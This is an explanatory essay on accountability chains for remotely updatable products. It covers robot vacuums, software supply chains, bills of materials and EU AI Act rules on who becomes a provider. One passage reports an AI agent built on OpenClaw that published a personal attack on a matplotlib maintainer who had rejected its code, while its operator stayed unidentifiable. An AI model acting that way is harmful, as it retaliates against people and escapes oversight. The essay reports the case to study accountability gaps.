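# Accountability chains: keeping control of automated systems with parties who answer for them

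## Control, accountability and the ways they come apart

An accountability chain is the sequence of parties who control an automated system over its life, together with the body each of them answers to. The idea applies to products that can be changed after delivery, such as connected devices, software packages and AI models. A maker can modify such a product remotely years after selling it, and that power can pass to someone else. A company may sell it along with a division, a volunteer may give it up, and a thief may copy the password that grants it. Sometimes the new holder cannot be found or has no reason to look after the system.

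### Who can change what a vacuum does tonight

Suppose a landlord buys a robot vacuum for a furnished flat. The landlord owns it and the tenant uses it. The manufacturer holds the signing key, a secret number it uses to mark new code as approved, and the vacuum checks for that mark before installing anything. A hosting company runs the servers that connect the vacuum to the tenant's phone, and another company wrote the navigation software.

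Legal title is a poor guide to which of the five parties can change the machine's behaviour right away. The landlord paid for the machine but can do nothing without visiting the flat. The tenant can start it, reschedule it or unplug it. The manufacturer can replace its whole program through the update channel, which delivers new code to devices already in use. The hosting company can cut off the service. The navigation firm has to wait for the manufacturer to include its next version in an update, unless its component fetches updates by itself.

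Early in 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He wanted to steer his own DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the security token that was supposed to prove he owned that one machine, but the servers accepted it for the other vacuums too. He could watch live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw to the news site The Verge.

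Harishankar Narayanan, by contrast, lost control of a vacuum he owned, an iLife A11. He noticed that it was constantly sending logs to the manufacturer and blocked the addresses that received them, but not the update servers. A few days later the machine stopped working, "as if someone remotely ordered it off", according to his blog, which is quoted in Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row* (2025). It ran at the service centre and failed again at home. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that he eventually got it running offline with custom hardware and his own scripts. The account rests on Narayanan's own investigation, so the deliberate shutdown is his finding, not an admission by iLife.

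Makers can design products to avoid at least some of this dependence. Wilmot (2026) reported in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* that in October 2026 DJI added a local data mode that lets the Romo 2 keep working offline.

### Control, ownership, responsibility, liability, accountability

In everyday speech, people use these five words interchangeably. Control is the practical power to change, command or stop a system, whoever owns or uses it. It always works through a specific control point, such as a signing key, an administrator account, a cloud server or a domain name. Ownership is legal title, which is the right to keep the system, sell it and exclude others from it. Azdoufal briefly controlled thousands of vacuums without owning them, and Narayanan owned a device but had little control over it.

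Responsibility is vaguer and can mean either a duty to see that something goes well or a share in its having gone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate it with liability. Liability is the narrower matter of who must by law compensate for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. For example, a company that settles a lawsuit without explaining anything has met a liability but has not given an account.

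*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that hears the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability requires all of these elements. A company that publishes its source code is transparent, but transparency alone does not give any particular person or body the ability to question the company.

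*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses Magna Carta as an early example to explain accountability. Clause 61 had the barons of England elect twenty-five of their number as the forum. When four of the twenty-five learned of an offence by the king or his officials, they were to go to the king, declare it and claim immediate redress. If he refused, the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which meant using soldiers. Bovens requires less than military force. He deliberately wrote "consequences" where others wrote "sanctions", because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but still secures redress, and because bad publicity can end a career.

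By that standard, DJI faced some accountability over the Romo, though only in a weak form. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw. Soon afterwards, Azdoufal showed that live data was still coming in from thousands of machines, including the one the journalist was reviewing, because the first patch had not reached every server, according to DroneXL (2026). Journalists are among the forums Bovens lists, and this journalist could question, judge and embarrass the company, but could not compel an answer or order a repair.

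Accountability also differs from control, although Bovens counts it as one form of control in the broad sense of having power over someone. Orders, directives and financial incentives also control people, but they don't require anyone to explain themselves to a forum. People can be accountable for things they don't directly control. In many parliamentary systems, for example, a minister answers to parliament for the errors of civil servants the minister has never met. People can also have control without being accountable for it, since Azdoufal would have answered to nobody if he had been malicious and careful.

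Responsibility without control is perhaps the worst combination for the person who has it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call it nominal responsibility, where a person is named as responsible but has no authority to intervene. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a related pattern, in which the visible human operator gets the blame while effective control lies elsewhere. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes that anyone assigning blame should first find out how control is distributed among boards, suppliers, specialist teams and frontline staff. In the vacuum example, that means finding out who holds the signing key before considering the tenant's responsibility.

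### What makes one holder less responsible than another

A "less responsible party" is a holder of control who does worse than the previous holder on at least one of four tests.

People can hold whoever controls a system to account only if they can identify and reach them. Nguyen and colleagues studied a case where they could not. An AI agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on the code-hosting site GitHub, on a blog and on X. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating it, so the maintainer had no one to complain to.

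The holder needs to be competent to keep the system safe, which includes finding a fault and repairing it everywhere in time. A large company can still fall short, as DJI's partial patch shows. The holder also needs to be able to pay for harm. Some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to cover the damage they might cause. Finally, the holder needs to benefit from taking care. A maker that hopes to sell the same customer another vacuum loses something by neglecting the first one, but a buyer who wants only the customer data may lose nothing.

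Hard cases arise when a holder passes some tests and fails others. The developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, never gave their names. After outsiders paid for a professional audit, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that the program appeared to be "relatively well-designed", with some glitches but no evidence of deliberate backdoors. A contrasting case would be a hypothetical listed company that ships products with poor security and seldom repairs them.

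| Test | TrueCrypt's developers | The careless listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Can others find and reach it? | No | Yes, through its registered office and directors |
| Is it competent? | Largely, on the audit's evidence | No, or it does not use its competence |
| Can it pay for harm? | Nobody would have known whom to bill | Yes, up to its assets and insurance |
| Does it gain from care? | Perhaps from pride or principle | Only if customers, courts or regulators make neglect expensive |

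Whether the volunteers or the company are less responsible depends on why one is asking. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which good officials and organisations have, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The volunteers do better on something like the virtue, and the company does better on the mechanism. Someone choosing encryption software to use this afternoon should probably prefer the volunteers' code. Someone who must rely on it for ten years has more reason to worry, because no one can require the volunteers to stay careful.

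In May 2014, between the two phases of the audit, the developers abandoned TrueCrypt, warned that it was not secure and told users to move to other products, SecurityWeek reported. The audit's second phase then found no severe design flaws that would make the program insecure in most instances. The warning is hard to reconcile with the audit, and no forum could call the developers in and ask what they had meant. Combining the four tests into a single score would hide a missing forum like this, so it is better to report them separately.

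### Four ways the two come apart

Accountable parties can lose control of a system without anyone transferring it. This can happen through dilution, where so many parties control parts of a system that nobody answers for the whole. Dilution is a version of the problem of many hands, which Bovens traces to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider can hardly tell who did what or who should answer for it. Bovens writes that conduct within a large organisation often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

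Forums have four ways of dealing with many hands inside an organisation. They can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts often treat the organisation as a single actor because they then don't have to work out which official did what. Holding any member answerable is quick too, but Bovens thinks it is rarely fair, since it treats the director who ordered a fraud the same as the clerk who processed the figures.

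None of this helps much when control is divided among several companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the older view assumed a vendor who assembled components into a finished product and took responsibility for it. Suppliers now tend to provide their components as running services and keep control of them, so typically no one actor controls the whole chain. Each may know little about firms even one or two steps away. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so even a diligent supplier could miss it. It proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That seems right in principle, but it requires knowing who the parties are, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes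 how firms take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

Transfer is a hand-over that the current holder agrees to, by sale, gift or merger. It is often harmless and sometimes an improvement, as when a tired volunteer passes a project to a well-funded foundation. The danger is that control points can change hands in an afternoon without the duties, records and know-how that should go with them. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports that when the agency, which advises the US government on telecommunications, asked for views on AI accountability, many respondents wanted it to "run with the AI system" through its entire lifecycle. A covenant on land works in a similar way, binding whoever holds the land next.

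In abandonment, the holder of control stops exercising it and passes it to no one. This happened with TrueCrypt. Copies kept working, but nobody was left with the standing to issue an official fix. Two successor projects took up TrueCrypt's code and had practical control of their own versions, but it was unclear whether the licence allowed them to use the code, and they had no predecessor to ask. CIO's *TrueCrypt cryptographic audit turns up little to fear* noted that the anonymous authors might have had to reveal themselves or hire a lawyer to enforce their copyright.

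Takeover means gaining control without the current holder's valid consent. Azdoufal's takeover was accidental and short. A deliberate intruder has good reason to avoid being identified and to keep the system running normally, so takeover is the hardest of the four to notice. It can also follow abandonment. If a defunct maker has let a domain name lapse, anyone can register it, and old devices may still be contacting it for instructions.

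### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that tend to weaken accountability as computers take over human tasks. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the barriers in 2022 and found that machine learning had heightened all four.

The problem of many hands is the barrier discussed earlier under dilution. Nissenbaum found it at several levels at once. No single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams and outside suppliers write the modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware adds its own faults. If the vacuum falls down the stairs, the cause might be the sensor, the code or the interface between them.

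"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because developers present errors as a natural hazard of programming for which nobody is to blame. As debugging tools improve, errors once considered unavoidable come to be seen as negligence. Machine learning has the opposite effect, because its statistical character makes some errors look inherent. Using the computer as a scapegoat means blaming the machine and inquiring no further. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the harm but had no intent.

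Ownership without liability bears most directly on control. Nissenbaum saw the software industry strengthening its property rights while avoiding liability for what its software did. It did this through licences. A customer who opened the box, or later clicked "I agree", accepted terms under which the maker kept its rights in the program and disclaimed responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues find newer forms of the same pattern. Firms invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, so the property right itself prevents the forum from questioning them. Makers of robots and self-driving cars blame the human user for misusing a product whose proper use they had left unclear. Companies assume ownership of the data that passes through their servers, with no clear rules on what they owe when someone steals it.

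Nissenbaum's complaint that software owners keep the benefits but disclaim liability is strongest where one party keeps both the control and the profit. OpenClaw's licence also disclaims liability, but it lets anyone copy and alter the code, so a volunteer who gives software away on those terms has not kept the benefits in the way she described. This difference does not help people harmed by the software.

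*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes a change in the law since 1996: the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software. The paper also notes that recording a downstream company as the owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. A buyer of any layered system might want the contract to include this point.

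Nguyen and colleagues think it is too hopeful to speak of barriers to accountability. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, accountability is unachievable because no available actor could answer and bear the consequences. Using three public sources, they found 17 of their 20 warning conditions in the OpenClaw case. Their claim covers only the arrangement as it stands, and they allow that changing it may make accountability possible. One such change would be a rule that every agent account must name a reachable operator.

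Cooper and colleagues have more confidence in strict liability for harms to which several parties contribute, placed on whoever is best positioned to prevent them. The victim doesn't have to prove which company was at fault, and the company held liable has a reason to take extraordinary care. But the victim must be able to find the defendant, and the defendant must be able to pay. If the operator were anonymous or the company had no money left, the victim would bear the loss even with a valid claim.

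## Listing everyone who can change or command a system

The parties who control a system are easier to find before anything has gone wrong, so anyone who wants to keep them accountable should start by listing the system's control points. For each one, the list should record who holds it, which body that holder answers to, whether the holder could pass it on without telling anyone, and how the people responsible for the system could take it back.

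### Where control sits

The update channel and its signing keys belong at the top of the list, because someone with both can replace almost all the software in the product. They need separate entries even if one company holds both, because someone who controls only the channel can still withhold updates, and someone who has only the key still needs a way to deliver code. The maker usually holds both and answers to its directors, its customers and the courts. But a key is just a number, so a thief can copy it without the maker noticing. The key's entry should name every person and build server that could have copied it. To take control back, the maker has to get devices to trust a new key, usually through an update signed with the old one.

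Whoever runs the cloud servers can command devices, or stop them by switching the service off. Often two companies have this power, the one that operates the software and the hosting company that owns the machines. The hosting company answers to its customer under a contract that the customer rarely writes. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard take-it-or-leave-it agreements in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw services at will. The maker can move to another host if it has kept its own copies of the software and data.

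Administrator accounts give access to the console that manages the devices, and maintainer accounts let people publish new versions of a software package. In practice, a person holds each account and can share its password, even if a company thinks of the account as its own. On many package registries, a maintainer can also add another maintainer without asking anyone. A company can quickly disable an employee's account, but it may have to persuade the registry to intervene if the problem is a volunteer's account, because the volunteer may answer to nobody else.

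Devices find their servers by domain name, and build tools find components by package name. Whoever holds the name receives the traffic, including anyone who registers it after it lapses. Encryption doesn't necessarily help, because the new holder of a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it. The device maker can try to buy the name back, or send devices an update that uses a different one.

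Some outside components update themselves, which gives their suppliers a second channel for updating the product. These suppliers answer to the maker by contract but usually have no direct relationship with the households. Suppliers can also change the product, less visibly, when the maker's build system automatically fetches the newest release of a component. The maker can regain control by specifying an exact version, but it then has to watch for security fixes itself.

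Physical access usually reaches only one unit at a time, but it can be very powerful, as Narayanan showed when he revived his vacuum. Households, repairers and thieves can all have it, and it passes to whoever holds the device next. If a secret taken from one machine works on the others, as Azdoufal's token did, access to that machine puts every unit at risk. The inventory should therefore record how far a control point reaches when tested, rather than how far its designers intended.

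### A home robot with 40,000 units in use

A hypothetical company of sixty people makes a robot that tidies floors and carries laundry. Households use 40,000 of them, of which 37,000 connect to the internet and 3,000 take updates from a memory stick. Of the connected robots, 21,000 have a speech module that updates itself. The last column of the inventory shows which of the four tests (finding, competence, paying and gaining from care) each holder fails.

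| Control point | Robots in reach | Holder | Answers to | How it could pass on unnoticed | How to take it back | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key and update channel | 40,000 | The maker; three engineers can use the key | Directors, customers, courts | Someone copies the key | Install a new key by update | None |
| Cloud servers | 37,000 | A large hosting company | The maker, by contract | The host subcontracts the work | Move to another host | None |
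| Console accounts | 37,000 | Eight staff, two contractors, one unknown person | The maker, except the unknown person | Someone shares a password | Disable the account | Finding, for one account |
| Domain name | 37,000 | A co-founder who left in 2023 | Nobody | The co-founder sells it or lets it lapse | Buy it, or change the name by update | Paying, gaining from care |
| Speech module | 21,000 | A two-person supplier | The maker, by contract | The supplier sells its business | Remove the module by update | Paying |
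| Navigation package | 40,000, at the next release | A volunteer known by a username | Nobody | The volunteer adds a maintainer | Keep a fixed, checked copy | Finding, paying |
| Service port | One at a time | Whoever has the robot | Varies | Someone sells or lends the robot | Recover and reset the robot | Varies |

The counts can't be added together because the same robot appears in several rows. Four of the seven entries fail at least one test, and three of those four reach 37,000 robots or more. The navigation package is the one I would expect a company to miss. The maker signs every release, so the volunteer's code arrives with a valid signature, but the signature shows only that the maker approved the release, not that anyone read the code.

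Every control point in the table could pass to someone else unnoticed, so the column records how this could happen. The maker could contractually require the host and the speech supplier to announce a sale or a subcontract, but that would not help it discover that a thief had copied a key.

Some of the worst failures are easy to repair. The maker can disable the unknown account for free, and can probably buy the domain cheaply from a former colleague while they are still on good terms. The speech module is harder to fix. Its supplier is easy to find and may be excellent at its job, but two people could not compensate thousands of households. The maker could ask the supplier to get insurance, or it could stop the module from updating itself and deliver the supplier's code through the maker's own update channel. The second option would remove the supplier's direct control, although the supplier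 would still be unable to pay compensation.

### The accountability horizon

The maker in this example knows who supplies the speech module, but it probably doesn't know who hosts the supplier's servers or whether the supplier rents its speech model from someone else. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but it may be unable to find out about anyone further away. Even a home thermostat can depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other parties own.

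The horizon also limits what firms can do about risk. The provider of an AI service doesn't know all the ways its customers will use it, and the customers don't know how the provider trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably, and that regulation built on risk management is arguably unsuitable here. I think this is too pessimistic for an inventory. If an entry is marked "unknown beyond this supplier", the maker still knows what to ask about before it renews the contract.

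How much of a system someone sees also depends on their role. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees a single component, while someone inside the provider sees a model, filters, review queues and layers of customisation. Two honest people could therefore produce inventories of very different lengths for the same product. Publishing the model's weights would not guarantee a complete inventory, because the software around the model may stay closed.

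Even a complete list goes out of date. In the University of Cambridge's interview *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), Cobbe says that who is involved and what they do "can change quite quickly". The chain may differ from one use to the next, so nobody can be sure beforehand which companies will take part. For example, a service that detects a face in a video might call a second service to identify the person, and the answer might trigger a third that raises an alert.

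AI agents make this worse, since an agent may search for and choose an outside service during a task. Neumann and Singh expect such agents to make supply chains much more dynamic. An inventory cannot list a supplier that the agent has not chosen yet, but it can list the people who decide which services the agent may use. Cobbe and colleagues point out, however, that an application built on one provider's service will typically keep using it, so the direct suppliers on the list may stay the same for years.

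Proposed ways to identify more of the companies involved include tracking data as it moves between them and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are. Customer checks may reveal only one or two more steps in the chain. European data protection law gives people a right to learn who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients can offer only general categories. A maker could also ask each direct supplier for its own inventory. A small supplier might agree, but a large cloud company has little reason to negotiate with a firm of sixty people.

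### What public documents reveal about ownership and dependence

Researchers can combine many public documents to see some of what individual companies cannot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* did this for AI, starting with 36 providers of large models. The researchers ran Google searches for each provider, month by month from November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They used a language model to extract each relationship from the results, with its type, direction and supporting text. By October 2026 they had over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared fewer than three times. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field they examined. Four had sources they could no longer check, and one was listed as a proposal when it was already established.

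The map makes it easy to trace a supply chain beyond the direct supplier. For example, one entry describes ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map also records changes of ownership, such as xAI buying the social network X in March 2025 and SpaceX buying xAI in February 2026. A company that depended on X would have had to update X's parent company in its inventory twice within a year, although Elon Musk led all three businesses.

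A company can also depend on a supplier that a competitor partly owns. In June 2025 Meta acquired 49% of Scale AI, which was preparing training data for Google and Microsoft. The deal made a competitor part owner of their supplier without any change in their own operations.

The best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the ties between companies. A network of 3,677 companies is as concentrated as if 51 equally connected companies held all the ties. For the 740 companies in computing hardware, the equivalent number is only about 18. Each number is calculated by squaring every company's share of the ties, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. These figures count reported relationships, not money or power, and the search began with large model providers, so well-known firms look more central than they might otherwise. Still, the same few companies are likely to appear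 in many rows of an inventory, so it helps to sort the list by holder as well as by control point, to see how much would fail if one holder did.

The map misses private deals because the researchers used only public documents. Even a well-publicised deal can be unclear. In February 2026, one outlet reported a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. About 80% of the relationships in the filtered map rest on a single document. Press releases are least likely to include the terms that matter most for control. ASML's announcement of its roughly 11% stake in Mistral AI did mention an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee, but a reader usually can't tell whether an investor can veto a sale or who keeps the passwords if a partnership ends.

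The map would also mislead someone looking for current controllers. It shows each relationship's status when the document came out, so a partnership that ended quietly may still look established. The researchers removed individual people from the filtered map because they were studying organisations, so the volunteer behind the robot's navigation package would not appear.

### What a bill of materials records

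A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, including components inside other components. Companies mainly use SBOMs to find which of their products contain a component with a reported flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

The current international baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with partner agencies from other countries. It has 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as who compiled it, when and with what tool. The other eight describe each component:

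- its name, version and licence
- its producer
- identifiers for looking it up in databases
- its relationship to other components
- a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and the method used to calculate it

None of these fields records who controls the component now, or whether that has changed. The producer field names the entity that created the component. For open-source software, CISA tells whoever compiles the list to name the original project or the organisation that maintains it, which is the closest the format comes to identifying who is in control now. But a project can keep its name while every maintainer is replaced. The hash changes only if the file does, and a new maintainer may not have published anything yet. CISA also asks for a new list with each new version of the software, but control can change without a new version.

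The 2026 guidance is more useful for an inventory than the 2021 version. It covers indirect components as well as direct ones, and whoever compiles a list must now distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. CISA worries that a cloud service's software may change so often that a new list for every change would overwhelm both provider and customer.

Many lists don't even name the original supplier. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined lists that GitHub generated automatically for 10,000 popular software projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None met the 2021 minimum, because the supplier information was missing, though most other core information was there.

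A company that relies on automated tools for its inventory can also miss components. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes a Python project whose requirements file named 15 components. Two common tools found only five, because they skipped every component for which the developers had allowed a range of versions. After the researchers converted the requirements to a format that lists exact versions and indirect components, the tools found 32.

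In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI version of this list. They fall into seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Some usefully extend the ordinary list. A model's entry can name several producers, including companies that fine-tuned it, and describe the earlier model it came from. The system's entry can list outside services and show how data flows to them.

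But the producer is still the "originator or manufacturer of the model", and no element records who can change or command it today. The security section has a place to describe access controls, but that description could show that a system limits access by role without naming who has those roles. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own. It left the element out, though it accepted that it could help people judge the damage from a compromise. This omission matters for an inventory because taking over a robot that acts on its own is worse than taking over one that waits for instructions.

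Model publishers also don't supply much of the information that the AI formats can already hold. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Every list had the complete required structure, but information about limitations, safety risks and environmental effects was often thin or absent. A tool can fill in a model's identifier automatically, but it can report these other details only if the publisher has documented them.

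A bill of materials is still a good starting point for the rows on outside components. The robot's maker could look up who can publish new versions of each component on the bill and record their names with the date it checked. Repeating the check before every release would reveal a new maintainer even if the code had not changed.

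## Dividing responsibility among makers, integrators and users

An inventory can show who can change a system, but the parties it lists may still disagree about who must ensure the system is safe. Responsibility can become diluted when each party relies on the others to do this. A component supplier may expect the company that assembles the product to test everything together, the assembler may expect components to arrive already tested, and the user may assume that both companies did their part.

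### What engineers leave to the next company

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought the guidelines' questions were not theirs to answer, because they lacked the power, the ability or the duty to deal with them.

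Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that the author of one part does not need to know about the rest. Some work to prevent harm fell to low-status staff, and engineers believed that other such work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. Scale, reputation and customers' wishes also influenced which precautions people took.

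The paper recommends "located accountability", a term from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in which people answer for what they can see and affect from their own position, including their dealings with the parties directly before and after them in the chain. Ethics checklists, by contrast, tend to assume that an engineer can see and control everything. Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common these attitudes were, and practice may have changed since 2023. But the paper's explanation doesn't require anyone to be careless, since every engineer can do the assigned job well while nobody asks how the finished system treats people.

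### Getting a fault repaired when several companies are involved

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four remedies for an injured party. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each remedy must be technically, physically and legally possible, and the companies whose cooperation it needs must either agree or have no choice.

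Their example is a hypothetical hospital that uses a speech-to-text model to transcribe doctors' notes. The supplier releases an update that improves the model overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The transcripts go into patients' electronic records, where another company's model uses them to estimate the risk of sepsis. That model starts to miss some high-risk patients. Doctors respond too slowly, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product, although its maker changed nothing. The speech company may not know that the sepsis company exists.

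The remedies depend on who owns the records system and the two models. If one company owns all three, it can probably find and repair the fault most easily. But it has little reason to admit fault, it can blame the hospital's implementation, and the hospital can't leave without replacing everything. If one company makes both models and an independent company runs the records system, the records company can see both the changed transcripts and their effects on patients, so it can warn people, but it can't alter the models.

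In an open market of small firms, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model, though this won't help if the replacement reads the same faulty transcripts. Suppliers in such a market are more likely to offer refunds because they compete for customers. Suing is also fairly simple if somebody can work out who did what.

Because the case is invented, it can't show how often remedies fail. But faulty updates do cause damage far from their source. Hopkins and colleagues mention the security company CrowdStrike, whose update in July 2024 stranded millions of air travellers and led Delta to sue. It was soon clear whose update was to blame, but a slightly worse transcription of a few words would be much harder to trace.

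### When a buyer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or education. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. An organisation that uses the system in its work, called a deployer, has lighter duties.

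Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
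- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act has separate rules for companies that modify general-purpose models.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the Act's definition of a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A large improvement is therefore not substantial if the provider planned for it, but a small unplanned change might be.

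Once someone else becomes the provider, the original company will "no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system". It must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider reasonably needs.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is Regulation 2026/1744, made this duty more specific. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The old and new wording, printed side by side in *Article 25*, show that the three routes to becoming a provider did not change. But the original company's help must now include, where relevant:

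- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

None of this applies if the original company has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of what goes into it that specifies what information and help they will give. The omnibus added AI models to the list of things supplied. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Companies can now also be fined for failing to cooperate with a new provider or to make these agreements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling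 for smaller firms.

The omnibus delayed these rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

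### The reconfigured hiring tool

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) tests these rules on several hypothetical cases. The paper is part of a CERRE think tank series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its contents.

A retailer buys an AI system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would suit the job.

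The tool was already high-risk, so the retailer becomes its provider if the changes amount to a substantial modification. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking outside applicants, and the retailer has given it a new purpose. The new data and video feature may also affect its accuracy and risks. Unless the vendor anticipated all these changes in its initial assessment, they are likely to be substantial. The retailer would then need a new conformity assessment, although under general EU product guidance it would not have to repeat tests on aspects it has not affected.

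The vendor would have to help. Having told customers not to change its product into a high-risk system would hardly excuse it, because the product was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. In June, Schnurr objected that the law didn't define the extent of this help. The omnibus's list partly addresses his objection, though a new provider and a vendor could still disagree over which documents are "sufficient".

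Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer might use the unaltered tool for all its vacancies, which expands the purpose without leaving the field of recruitment.
- It might retrain the tool each year on the latest applications, and find that accuracy has shifted slightly between demographic groups.
- It might change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. This could change who gets an interview without changing any code.
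- The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. The vendor would then be the one modifying the tool.

Who has to reassess a system after a change depends heavily on what the vendor's first assessment covered. Schnurr describes the scope of that assessment as a strategic choice, because a broader one covers more later changes. A vendor might assess every setting that customers can reach, or assess only the factory settings and leave the rest to customers.

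He wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. His sponsors would benefit from that, but they might be less happy with the safeguard he suggests, which is to check periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. When he wrote, the Commission was still preparing its guidance on which updates count as substantial modifications.

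Article 25 can also weaken accountability chains because it moves the provider's duties to whoever modified the system, even if the vendor still hosts the software and can update it. The retailer would be responsible for the compliance of a tool that another company could change at any time. If the vendor then made a substantial modification, the duties would presumably move back. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the vendor might not know that it had stopped being the provider. The retailer and vendor can fix this in their contract by requiring each to notify the other before making a change.

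### Four hospital systems and no substantial modification

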